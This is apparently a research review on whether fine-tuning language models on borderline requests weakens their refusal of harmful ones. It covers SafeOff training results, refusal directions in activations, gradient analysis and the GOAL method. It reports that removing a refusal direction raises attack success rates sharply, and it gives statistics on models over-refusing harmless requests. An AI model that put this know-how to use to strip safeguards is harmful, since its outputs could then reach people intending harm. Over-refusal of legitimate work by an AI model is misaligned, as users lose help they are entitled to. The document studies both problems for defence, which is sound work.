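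Even a score of 5 doesn't always mean that the reply would be useful to someone intending harm. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asks for a website for cheating in exams, and the model gives a generic outline with a login page and a database. In another, the prompt asks for a fake news story that would cause panic, and the reply reads like a conventional report on global warming. The judge gave both replies a 5. Fraser and colleagues found something similar in their hate-speech tests. As training continued, their small Llama model fulfilled more of the unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of the replies that fulfilled a request changed little.

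Models with similar ASRs can also differ in how harmful their answers are. When Wang and colleagues added 1,500 examples from SAMSum, the set of conversations with summaries, the ASR was 95% and the harm score was 2.43. With 2,000 examples, the ASR was 96% but the harm score was only 1.90. The trigger-word grid has only ASR figures, so we can tell from the 69% how far refusal fell in the most affected version, but little about how dangerous its answers were.

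### Does stronger initial refusal cause more harm?

The best test of the size of the change uses four versions of the same data. For each of 100 Alpaca examples, Wang and colleagues chose four rewrites of the request, each of which the model was more likely to refuse than the last, and paired them all with the original answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version for 250 steps. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training, the harm scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.01 for the untrained model and 1.00 for the model trained on the original requests.

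Harm rose with the initial refusal rate, even though the answers and the amount of training were the same. More than half of the increase came between the 6% and 18% versions, while the step from 18% to 49% added 0.10. With one training run per version, a difference that small may be due to chance.

The versions could also differ in other ways. Wording that provokes more refusals may be stranger or fit the unchanged answer less well. For instance, one SafeOff request asks the model to be more concise about a virus, but the target answer is the original general description of the coronavirus. If such mismatches were more common in the versions that the model refused more, part of the rise in harm could come from training on ill-fitting answers, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of training on requests the model used to refuse.

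Wang and colleagues also tried to test whether the damage comes specifically from learning to answer where the model used to refuse. If it does, training the model to refuse the same rewritten requests should leave safety intact. They ran this test twice on Llama-3.1-8B. When every target was the same refusal sentence, the model gave that sentence in reply to everything, including all 200 ordinary instructions. With 154 different refusals as targets, it still refused 66.5% of the ordinary instructions. Both models had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but models that refuse this often would score zero whatever caused the damage in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the question as unresolved.

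### Diluting the data

A developer would rarely train a model on borderline requests alone. Wang and colleagues varied the share of SafeOff examples in a set of 1,000 and filled the rest with plain Alpaca examples. After 1,000 steps, Llama-3.2-3B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11% when SafeOff made up a tenth of the data, 15% at half, 30% at seven tenths, 72% at nine tenths and 94% with SafeOff alone. The harm score stayed below 1.5 up to seven tenths, then rose to 2.27 at nine tenths and 2.47 with SafeOff alone.

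On these figures, even a fairly large minority of altered requests does limited damage. Their other dilution test, which kept 1,000 SafeOff examples and added 500 to 2,000 examples from either SAMSum or GSM8K, a set of maths problems, was less reassuring. The ASR stayed at 79% or higher in seven of the eight mixtures and was still 56% in the other, which had 2,000 maths problems. The harm score fell in every mixture, to between 1.53 and 2.43, but it didn't fall steadily as they added more data.

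When SafeOff made up half of the training data, the ASR was 15% if the other half was Alpaca and 86% if it was SAMSum, so the share of altered requests can't be the whole explanation. The SAMSum mixture had twice as many SafeOff examples, which may have mattered. Alpaca may also preserve refusals better than summaries do. It contains general instructions like those SafeOff was made from, which may let the model learn how the altered requests differ from ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of examples and the kind of added data separately, so either could explain the difference.

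None of these mixtures included harmful requests paired with refusals, though developers commonly add them. When other researchers added them, their models still refused almost all AdvBench requests. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) reports 99% refusal from Llama-2-7b-chat after ordinary fine-tuning on such a mixture, and *EVOREFUSE* (2025) reports 97% to 100% from Llama-3.1-8B.

### Do the weights change in the same way?

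If harmful and altered harmless data train the same switch, they might change the model's weights in similar ways. Wang and colleagues compared the changes in one group of weight matrices in the attention layers, which pass information between words, after 25 training steps on 100 examples. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

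Across all of these weights, the SafeOff change was much more similar to the change from training on the original Alpaca requests (0.62) than to the changes from training on two harmful data sets (0.14 and 0.30). But the change from the original requests was almost as similar to the two harmful changes, at 0.11 and 0.29, as the SafeOff change was. The harmful changes had a similarity of only 0.26 to each other. We can't learn much from this measure about what makes training harmful, because it rates ordinary Alpaca about as close to one harmful data set as the two harmful data sets are to each other.

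Wang and colleagues then looked only at the 5% of weights where SafeOff and the original requests differed most. In these weights, similarity to the two harmful sets was 0.13 and 0.23 for SafeOff, and 0.04 and 0.20 for the original requests. SafeOff and the original requests were now almost unrelated to each other (−0.06), but a low figure was likely because the weights were chosen for that difference. The differences in similarity to the harmful sets are small but in the direction the hypothesis predicts. This is much weaker evidence than the harm scores.

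### How near does this come to natural borderline requests?

Developers usually train on borderline requests written by people or language models, without optimizing each request against the model's own refusals. Three of Wang and colleagues' control experiments are closer to this practice than SafeOff is. The figures are for Llama-3.2-3B on AdvBench after 1,000 steps.

| Training data | ASR | Harm score |
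|---|---|---|
| Plain Alpaca | 4% | 1.04 |
| Original requests, answers from a less safety-trained model | 5% | 1.24 |
| Requests paraphrased without regard to safety | 16% | 1.27 |
| Requests rewritten in an over-cautious style | 23% | 1.55 |
| SafeOff | 94% | 2.47 |

The over-cautious set is probably the control closest to natural borderline data. A language model rewrote harmless instructions in an overly cautious style without changing the answers. Training on this set raised the ASR from 4% to 23%, a real loss of safety but far smaller than with SafeOff. Much of the increase may have come from the paraphrasing, because training on plain paraphrases produced an ASR of 16%.

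The resemblance is loose, however, because cautious wording is different from wording that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the model refused the over-cautious requests before training. If it already answered most of them, there was little refusal to reverse, and the small effect isn't evidence about whether compliance spreads. They acknowledge that training may have only weakly changed how the model responds to the training requests, or that the change may have failed to transfer, and that the result can't show which.

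The other two controls are less relevant to this question. One uses plain paraphrases of ordinary instructions, which measure how much damage rewording does by itself but are not borderline requests. The other keeps the requests and replaces the answers, so it tests whether training on a less cautious model's harmless answers passes on that model's habits.

The trigger-word data resemble natural pseudo-harmful requests in that both contain harmless requests with words that set off a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to such cues, which the model learns from the harmless wording in harmful training requests. In natural requests, these cues are part of the sentence's meaning and appear in different places, so a model can't deal with them by position alone. But it could learn another narrow rule, such as that "kill" is harmless near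 a computing term. A varied set of requests would presumably make such rules harder to find, which could help the model answer new borderline requests but also make the change more likely to spread to harmful ones.

Natural borderline requests also tend to provoke fewer refusals than Wang and colleagues' strongest rewrites. *EVOREFUSE* reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 1% to 14% of the requests in each of eight pseudo-harmful test sets, including 13% of XSTest's safe requests. It refused 65% of a ninth set, which the same researchers had optimized to make that model refuse. The rates for the first eight sets are closest to those for the two mildest of the four matched SafeOff versions, where the model refused 6% and 18% of the requests and the harm scores were 1.07 and 1.62. Those scores suggest that training on natural borderline requests could spread to harmful ones hardly at all or to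 a moderate degree.

A developer can raise the initial refusal rate without rewriting any requests by keeping only those that the model refuses. Some existing collections already come close to this. In *Just Enough Shifts*, for example, Llama-2-7b-chat failed to comply with about 70% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Training on requests selected this way could require as large a change in the model as training on SafeOff does, and the requests would be more naturally worded. Wang and colleagues did not train on such data or test whether their trained models answered new borderline requests from sets like XSTest. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the refusal boundary moved evenly towards the harmful requests or moved further for some kinds of request than for others.

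The size of the effect on commercial models is also uncertain. The largest model here has eight billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used LoRA rather than training every weight. Larger models may separate borderline and harmful requests more clearly, and full training could make the change broader or more precise. Who writes the answers may also matter. Fraser and colleagues found that training a small Llama model on its own answers to Alpaca and Dolly questions made it much less harmful than training on the answers supplied with those data sets. A developer who has the model write its own replies to borderline requests might therefore see less damage than Wang and colleagues did with the same requests.

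## How close do borderline and harmful requests lie inside the model?

A model's internal representations of borderline and harmful requests are often similar just before it replies, but they are easier to tell apart slightly earlier, at the end of the user's request. So a model can have the information it needs to answer borderline requests and refuse harmful ones. It may still not learn to use that information, because the usual training objective doesn't require it to.

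### How researchers read activations

A language model breaks text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a token's activations at one layer form a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

To look for a direction in this space that corresponds to refusal, researchers average the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, then subtract:

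r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

This vector, r, is the difference of means. Scaling r to length 1 gives r̂, and the inner product r̂·x measures how far a request with activations x lies along the direction. While the model runs, researchers can remove the direction by replacing x with x − (r̂·x)r̂, or strengthen it by replacing x with x + αr, where α sets the strength. If the replies change, the direction affects the model's behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

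A linear probe predicts a label, such as harmful or harmless, from a weighted sum of the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Accuracy must also be measured on new examples, because a probe with thousands of dimensions can fit almost any labels on a few hundred training examples.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the difference of means to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer and each fixed template token between the user's request and the reply. They then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal.

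Removing that one direction disabled much of the refusal. In Qwen 7B, the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. In Llama-2 7B, it rose from zero to 22.6% with the default system prompt and was 79.9% without that prompt. Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

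If all refusals depend on one direction, training that weakens it for borderline requests should weaken it for harmful ones too. But the original method for finding this direction compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so it can't show whether the direction represents harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

### More than one dimension

Later work found that refusal takes up more than one dimension. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. These families form cones in the activation space.

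*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) tests how many directions must be removed before refusal fails. The method trains a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on similar topics, then finds the directions in which the classifier's output changes fastest. Winninger removed one, three or five of these directions from four Qwen 3 models, which reason at length before they reply. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, where a judge model counts only replies that contain harmful information.

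| Model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Larger models kept more of their refusal behavior after one direction was removed. Size can't be the whole explanation, because removing one direction gave an attack success rate of 77% in Qwen2.5-7B and 78% in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model tested by Arditi and colleagues. Reasoning training may matter more, although the two studies also used different judges.

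It is less clear what the extra directions represent. Removing random directions had no such effect except in the smallest model, so the result isn't just damage from the editing. But removing the extra directions did little when Winninger left the first one in place, and adding the third or fourth to harmless requests did not noticeably produce refusals. The extra directions may support the main one without being able to trigger a refusal themselves.

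Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions in each of three models, from categories such as hate speech, help with crime, questions too vague to answer, and over-refusal on XSTest. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost unrelated.

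Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, half of which the unmodified model already refused. At the strengths they report for Gemma, refusal rose to 92–100% on the harmful prompts and 93–100% on the harmless ones. Rates this high leave little room for differences, but harmful and harmless refusals also rose together at lower strengths. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a legal warning or a statement that the model has no body.

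They explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The 11 directions combine a small core of shared features with others specific to a topic or style, so two refusals can have quite different directions and still depend partly on the same features.

### Over-refused requests near the harmful ones

The most direct evidence that borderline and harmful requests lie close together comes from Pan and colleagues, who compared harmful, harmless and over-refused requests. They projected the final token's last-layer activations onto two dimensions. The groups formed separate clusters, but the over-refused requests, taken from the hard subset of OR-Bench, often lay near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

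They also found that many of the 80,000 prompts in the full OR-Bench set lie close to ordinary harmless requests, and models seldom refuse them. A set of "borderline" requests may therefore contain many that aren't borderline for the model being trained, and training on those would be a weak test of whether compliance spreads to harmful ones.

In a second study, *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish 100 malicious prompts that each model refused from 100 benign prompts that it answered. The probes separated the two groups with high accuracy on held-out examples, but classed 100 over-refused prompts from OR-Bench as malicious.

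Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models perceive these harmless prompts as malicious, but the probe may simply have learned to detect an upcoming refusal. The models refused every malicious prompt in the training set and answered every benign one, so the probe could separate the two without detecting harm. Because the models also refused the harmless prompts, such a probe would classify them as malicious regardless of how the models represented their content.

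Zhang and colleagues converted Llama-3-8B's activations at each layer into the words they would make most likely. Malicious prompts produced mostly negative words and benign prompts mostly positive ones, while over-refused prompts produced a mixture, including both "sure" and "unfortunately". This mixture fits a request close to the boundary between harmful and benign better than one the model firmly treats as harmful.

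### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where only one of them was present. They examined Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last template token before the reply. At each position, they computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and the average for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for refused harmless requests and for answered harmful requests.

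At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, and refused harmless requests from XSTest lay closer to the other harmless ones. At the last template token, the activations grouped by refusal, and the same requests lay closer to refused harmful ones. This difference between positions may largely explain the results of Pan and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, who both used the last token. A real difference between the test sets could also contribute, because OR-Bench created its prompts by rewriting toxic ones, which may leave stronger traces of harm than are found in XSTest's handwritten questions.

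Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals do different things by appending a question to each request that asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request, and the refusal direction mainly made a negative reply more likely. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

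Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. It correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. For harmful requests that the models had answered, its accuracy was 93.9% in Llama 2 but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Those harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, so some apparent errors may reflect disagreement about what is harmful.

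In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, yet the harmfulness signal for those requests and the refusal representation hardly changed. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern after harmless fine-tuning, where a refusal signal survived but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it. Fine-tuning can apparently make a model comply with harmful requests even when its internal signals of harmfulness or refusal remain.

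### Over-refusals that vary by task

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue that over-refusal has a different structure from correct refusal. They gave their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis on text that was sometimes sensitive. For example, they count a refusal to classify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" as an over-refusal, because the task itself is harmless.

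The activations grouped mainly by task. Over-refused requests lay inside the cluster for their own task, close to the requests that the model answered. The direction from answered to refused requests varied between tasks for over-refusals but was fairly consistent for harmful refusals. In Llama, the best single direction captured 79.7% of the set of harmful-refusal directions but only 46.9% of the set of over-refusal directions. It also took more dimensions to account for 80% of the variation in activations for over-refusals than for harmful refusals.

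A linear probe identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Another distinguished over-refusals from harmful refusals with perfect accuracy, starting in the early layers. Maskey and colleagues warn that this second result may reflect surface wording, because the two groups came from different data sets with different vocabulary. A perfect score so early fits that explanation, since the model has done little processing by then.

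The evidence is also narrower than the general claim. All 48 over-refusals in the original five-task data came from translation and sentiment analysis. In a larger set with twelve tasks, the gap was 78.9% against 74.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and 73.5% against 67.3% in Gemma-3-4B, smaller than the gap of 79.7% against 46.9% in Llama. The over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions were nearly the same in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.67 in Llama.

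Maskey and colleagues then tried to remove over-refusals without reducing correct refusals. Removing the general refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it reduced refusal of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. Adjusting the activations separately for each task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more correct refusals, but the model still refused only 30% of harmful requests, less than half the original rate.

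### Removing a false-refusal vector

An earlier method came much closer to a clean separation. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed a true-refusal vector from harmful requests and a false-refusal vector from pseudo-harmful ones, with ordinary harmless requests as the comparison for both. They used 128 requests of each kind. Since the two vectors overlapped, they subtracted the shared part:

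w′ = w − λ(v·w)v,

where w is the false-refusal vector, v is the true-refusal vector scaled to length 1, and λ = 1 removes the overlap completely. They then removed one vector at a time from Llama-2-7B's activations and measured how often the model complied.

| Vector removed | Harmful requests | OR-Bench hard subset | Difficult safe XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
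| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False refusal, overlap included | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal, overlap subtracted | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

Removing the original false-refusal vector made the model answer every pseudo-harmful request from OR-Bench, but also almost half of the harmful requests. Removing the vector after subtracting its overlap with the true-refusal vector hardly changed compliance with harmful requests, but still more than quadrupled compliance with the OR-Bench requests. Much of what produces false refusals in this model can therefore be changed with little effect on true refusals.

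The method also worked in four other models, though less strongly. Compliance with the hard OR-Bench requests rose by 13 to 26 percentage points, and harmful compliance changed by between −1.5 and +3.0 points. When a classifier judged the content of Llama-2-7B's replies, harmful compliance rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, a larger increase than the table shows but still a small one. The model complied with none of XSTest's unsafe requests, even though they closely resemble the safe ones.

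Joad and colleagues removed an over-refusal direction without this subtraction, and the effect varied widely by model. Qwen-7B then answered 73.5% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, compared with 32.9% for Llama-3-8B and 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma figure isn't good evidence that borderline and harmful requests are separate inside the model, because removing a direction taken from ordinary safety refusals made it answer only 1.8%. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories made it answer 81.1%, so Gemma's refusals had a large shared component that neither of the other directions captured.

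### What should happen to harmful requests?

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal signal exceeds a threshold. The signal is 1 unit above the threshold for a borderline request, 1.5 units above for a mildly harmful one and 4 units above for a blatantly harmful one. If training lowers the signal by 2 units for every request, the model answers the borderline and mildly harmful requests but still refuses the blatantly harmful one, by a margin of 2 units instead of 4. A test on blatantly harmful requests would show no change, although a jailbreak could now more easily get the model to answer them.

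Training could instead change how the model recognises harm near the boundary. If the signal falls by 2 units for the borderline request alone, the model answers that request, and the margins for both harmful requests don't change. The effect could also be between these extremes, with the signal falling most for requests that resemble the training data.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model may refuse pseudo-harmful requests even when it represents them as harmless. If it already represents a question about killing a Python process as harmless, the fault lies in the step from that representation to refusal, where the word "kill" has too much influence. Training could fix this by making refusal depend more on whether the model represents a request as harmful, which might also strengthen refusal of harmful requests that avoid suspicious words. Or it could make the model less likely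 to refuse requests of every kind.

Dual-use requests seem riskier on this account. The shop owner's question about shoplifting methods does relate to harm, so some harmfulness signal inside the model may be warranted. To answer the question, the model has to learn either to distinguish more finely how much detail to give or not to refuse when the harmfulness signal is moderate. The second lesson would also apply to many harmful requests. The studies described here don't measure dual-use requests separately, so this is a conjecture.

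### Why training may not use the separation

When a model is fine-tuned only on answered borderline requests, weakening a refusal signal they share with harmful requests can fit the data as well as learning to tell the two apart. The loss is computed only on the training requests, so it doesn't favor learning the distinction, even if a probe could easily detect it inside the model.

The overlap between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions gives a rough idea of the risk. If training shifted the activations for every request by a distance d against the over-refusal direction, it would also shift them against the harmful-refusal direction by d times the cosine similarity between the two. With Maskey and colleagues' figures from the twelve-task data, that second shift is 0.67d in Llama and 0.90d in Gemma. Fine-tuning could do more or less damage than this calculation suggests, because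 it changes weights, and the same change in weights can affect different requests differently.

In the false-refusal experiment, the researchers could find a vector that removed false refusals using only pseudo-harmful and ordinary harmless requests, but that vector also removed many true refusals. To find a safer version, they also needed harmful requests, which let them identify the overlap with true refusals and subtract it. Training a model only to answer borderline requests provides no comparable information about which refusals to keep.

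## Why would a training step on one request change the answer to another?

A training step on one request can change the answer to another because both answers depend on the same weights. Training a model to answer a borderline request can weaken its refusal of a harmful one, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how each answer depends on those weights. A short calculation shows which to expect.

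### The effect of one small step

For a request x, let r be a refusal and a an answer, and define

m(x) = log p(r | x) − log p(a | x).

If the model can only give one of these two replies, it refuses with probability B(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−m(x))), where m(x) is the margin. At m = 0 it refuses half the time, and at m = 3 it refuses 95% of the time.

Suppose a developer trains the model to answer a borderline request b. The loss L is the negative log-probability of the target answer, and a step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L. For a small step, the margin of a harmful request h changes by about

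Δm(h) ≈ −η ⟨∇m(h), ∇L⟩.

The gradient ∇m(h) points in the direction that would make the model refuse h more firmly. The inner product is large and positive when the weights that make the model refuse h also keep it from answering b, and training on b then weakens refusal of h. It is near zero when the two replies depend on different weights or when the effects cancel out. When it is negative, training on b strengthens refusal of h.

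### An example with two weights

In a toy model, refusals depend on two weights. One sets how much alarming wording counts towards refusal, and the other sets how much a harmful purpose counts. Each request has a score for wording and a score for purpose, and m is the weighted sum of the two scores. Both weights start at 1.

The training request asks how to kill a Python process. Its wording scores 2 and its plainly harmless purpose scores −1, so m = 1 and the model refuses 73% of the time. In this model, the loss gradient is the refusal probability times the request's scores, or 0.73 × (2, −1) = (1.46, −0.73). A step with η = 0.5 moves the weights from (1, 1) to about (0.27, 1.37), which lowers the refusal rate for the training request to 30%.

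The table shows what happens to three harmful requests. Before the step, each has m = 3 and a refusal rate of 95%.

| Harmful request | Scores (wording, purpose) | Inner product | m after the step | Refusal after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming words, mildly harmful purpose | (2, 1) | 2.19 | 1.90 | 87% |
| Some alarming words, harmful purpose | (1, 2) | 0 | 3.00 | 95% |
| Neutral words, very harmful purpose | (0, 3) | −2.19 | 4.10 | 98% |

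If the training request is instead dual-use, scoring 1 for wording and 1 for purpose, a step of the same size lowers both weights to 0.56, and refusal of all three harmful requests falls to 84%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how pseudo-harmful training could help the model separate harmful requests from harmless ones in some cases, while dual-use training could make it less likely to refuse across all cases.

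The effect of a training step also depends on how often the model initially refuses the request. All else equal, a request that the toy model refuses 88% of the time produces a gradient about 15 times as large as one it refuses 6% of the time. This fits the safety offset study, where harm rose with the initial refusal rate across four versions of the same data.

### Limits of the one-step calculation

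Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that an update can start perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, with an inner product of zero, and still curve into them later. It derives that, under three conditions on the shape of the loss function, the decline in safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the decline by 16.

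Guo and colleagues also measured how sharply the model's safety behaviour responds to small changes in its weights. After fine-tuning on harmless data, this sensitivity became concentrated in late layers. They link this shift to a disruption in the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

The margin also doesn't always show how the probability of each reply changed. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that preference training can make the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies rise or fall together, because their gradients overlap. If refusal becomes much less likely and a harmful answer slightly less likely, m falls, but the model may produce some other reply.

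### How refusal training affects borderline requests

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, used the same kind of calculation to explain why models refuse harmless requests even when their training data include correct answers to such requests. They compared gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat for 1,200 harmful requests, 1,200 plainly harmless ones and 1,200 over-refused ones.

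The gradients for refusing harmful requests closely resembled one another. They had little similarity to the gradients for answering plainly harmless requests, substantially more to those for answering over-refused requests, and more still to those for refusing over-refused requests. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore also tends to push it towards refusing the over-refused ones.

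Chen and colleagues also found that the harmful gradients lie mostly in a few directions. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the gradients' combined squared length. The cumulative explained ratio is the share that the top k directions account for:

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²),

where the σ values measure the strength of each direction, in descending order, and n is their total number. The table gives this ratio for the top ten directions, with 200 requests in each group.

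| Requests and target replies | CER(10) | CER(10) after subtracting the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Harmless requests, the same refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmless requests, helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals raised the ratio from 0.29 to 0.57, so repetitive refusal texts explain part of the concentration. Using harmful requests raised it further, to 0.78. Some of that increase could come from similar wording, because the harmful set draws partly on AdvBench, which has many near-duplicates.

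Their first proposition gives a condition under which a small step on harmful examples makes the model favour refusing an over-refused request. Within the top directions, which they call the refusal subspace, the gradient from the harmful examples must line up more with refusing that request than with answering it. The difference must also be larger than any effect from outside those directions.

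The condition held for 70% to 84% of over-refused requests, across three models and five passes through the training data. But in the median case, the effect from inside the subspace was only 1.16 to 1.25 times as large as the effect from outside it. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in margin was low, at 0.24 to 0.37, even for a single step, so the calculation captures a real tendency but doesn't reliably predict what happens to individual requests.

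### Why overlapping activations matter

The activations discussed in the previous section help determine these gradients. For a single weight matrix and one token from each request, the inner product of the two gradients is

(x_b · x_h)(δ_b · δ_h),

where each x is the activations entering the matrix and each δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. A step on one request therefore has most effect on another when both the activations and the required changes in output are similar.

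Chen and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could separate 200 harmful requests from 200 over-refused ones in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random over-refused one, rose from 0.61 at layer 1 to 0.86 at layer 13, then fell to 0.68 at layer 29. Guessing would give 0.5. The two kinds of request are easiest to tell apart in the middle of the network and overlap more, though not completely, in the deeper layers.

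When Chen and colleagues applied their method only to layer 13, the layer with the clearest separation, the model complied with 78.7% of safe XSTest requests, slightly less than the 80.0% before training. Training layers 12 to 22 raised compliance to 95.1%.

### Does the effect also run in the other direction?

Chen and colleagues prove that training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it more likely to refuse borderline ones. It does not follow that training the model to answer borderline requests makes it more likely to answer harmful ones, which is the case that concerns developers here.

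To see what is missing, write g_r(x) for the loss gradient when the target is a refusal of x, and g_a(x) when it is an answer. To first order, refusal training on h raises the margin of b when

⟨g_r(h), g_r(b)⟩ > ⟨g_r(h), g_a(b)⟩.

Answer training on b lowers the margin of h when

⟨g_a(b), g_a(h)⟩ > ⟨g_a(b), g_r(h)⟩.

The two inequalities have the same right-hand side but different left-hand sides. The second needs a further assumption, that learning to answer the borderline request is more like learning to answer the harmful one than learning to refuse the harmful one. Chen and colleagues' gradient comparisons don't include harmful requests with compliant answers, so they can't test this assumption.

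In the two-weight example, the assumption holds whenever the harmful request loses margin in the table, because answering is the opposite of refusing. In real replies, an answer and a refusal are both fluent text, often about the same subject, so their gradients can have a lot in common. Taken alone, Chen and colleagues' finding that g_a(b) resembles g_r(h) counts against transfer, because when the inner product of these two gradients is positive, learning to answer b makes the refusal of h more likely. The margin of h then falls only if a harmful answer gains even more.

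The earlier experiments don't settle whether the assumption holds. He and colleagues ranked harmless examples using a similar comparison of gradients, but Guo and colleagues' results cast doubt on such rankings. The safety offset study's comparison of weight changes was inconclusive. Measuring both inner products on natural borderline requests would test the assumption more directly.

### Removing the overlap from the training step

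Chen and colleagues' remedy, GOAL (Gradient Orthogonalization with Contrastive Learning), changes the gradient before each step. For an over-refused request with gradient g, the training uses

g̃ = g − Pg,

where Pg is the part of g that lies in the refusal subspace. The gradients for harmful and ordinary requests stay as they are. A second training objective pushes the final-layer activations of harmful and over-refused requests apart.

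Under their second proposition, the projected step has no overlap with the harmful gradients inside the refusal subspace, and a small enough step still makes the correct answer more likely if some of g lies outside that subspace. The step can still overlap with the harmful gradients outside the subspace.

The training set had 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary instructions with answers and 100 over-refused requests with answers. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The last column combines four sets of harmful prompts, with counts calculated from the reported safety scores.

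| Training | Compliance, hard OR-Bench | Compliance, safe XSTest | Unsafe replies, JailbreakBench (of 100) | Unsafe replies, four other sets (of 516) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 80.0% | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 89.8% | 4 | 11 |
| Projection only | 72.0% | 92.0% | 5 | 10 |
| Full GOAL | 77.0% | 95.1% | 4 | 7 |

Training with GOAL led to more answers to borderline requests than ordinary fine-tuning did, without a visible loss of safety. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture produced most of the gain on OR-Bench, and it led to only ten more unsafe replies out of 516. Projection alone prevented one of these. On the newer Qwen3-8B, GOAL raised compliance with the hard OR-Bench requests from 84.4% to 86.1%, and safety hardly changed.

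The second inequality above suggests why projection may do little to protect refusals. Projection removes most of the overlap between answering b and refusing h, but that overlap may have helped preserve the refusal. It doesn't specifically remove the overlap between answering b and answering h, which is what would make harmful compliance more likely.

Chen and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the choice of subspace matters. Compliance on the hard OR-Bench requests was 59.7% when the projection removed random directions and 51.2% when it removed the main directions of harmless gradients. Both were lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the harmful directions matter for reducing over-refusal. The researchers report only compliance for these controls, so it is unclear whether the choice also matters for safety.

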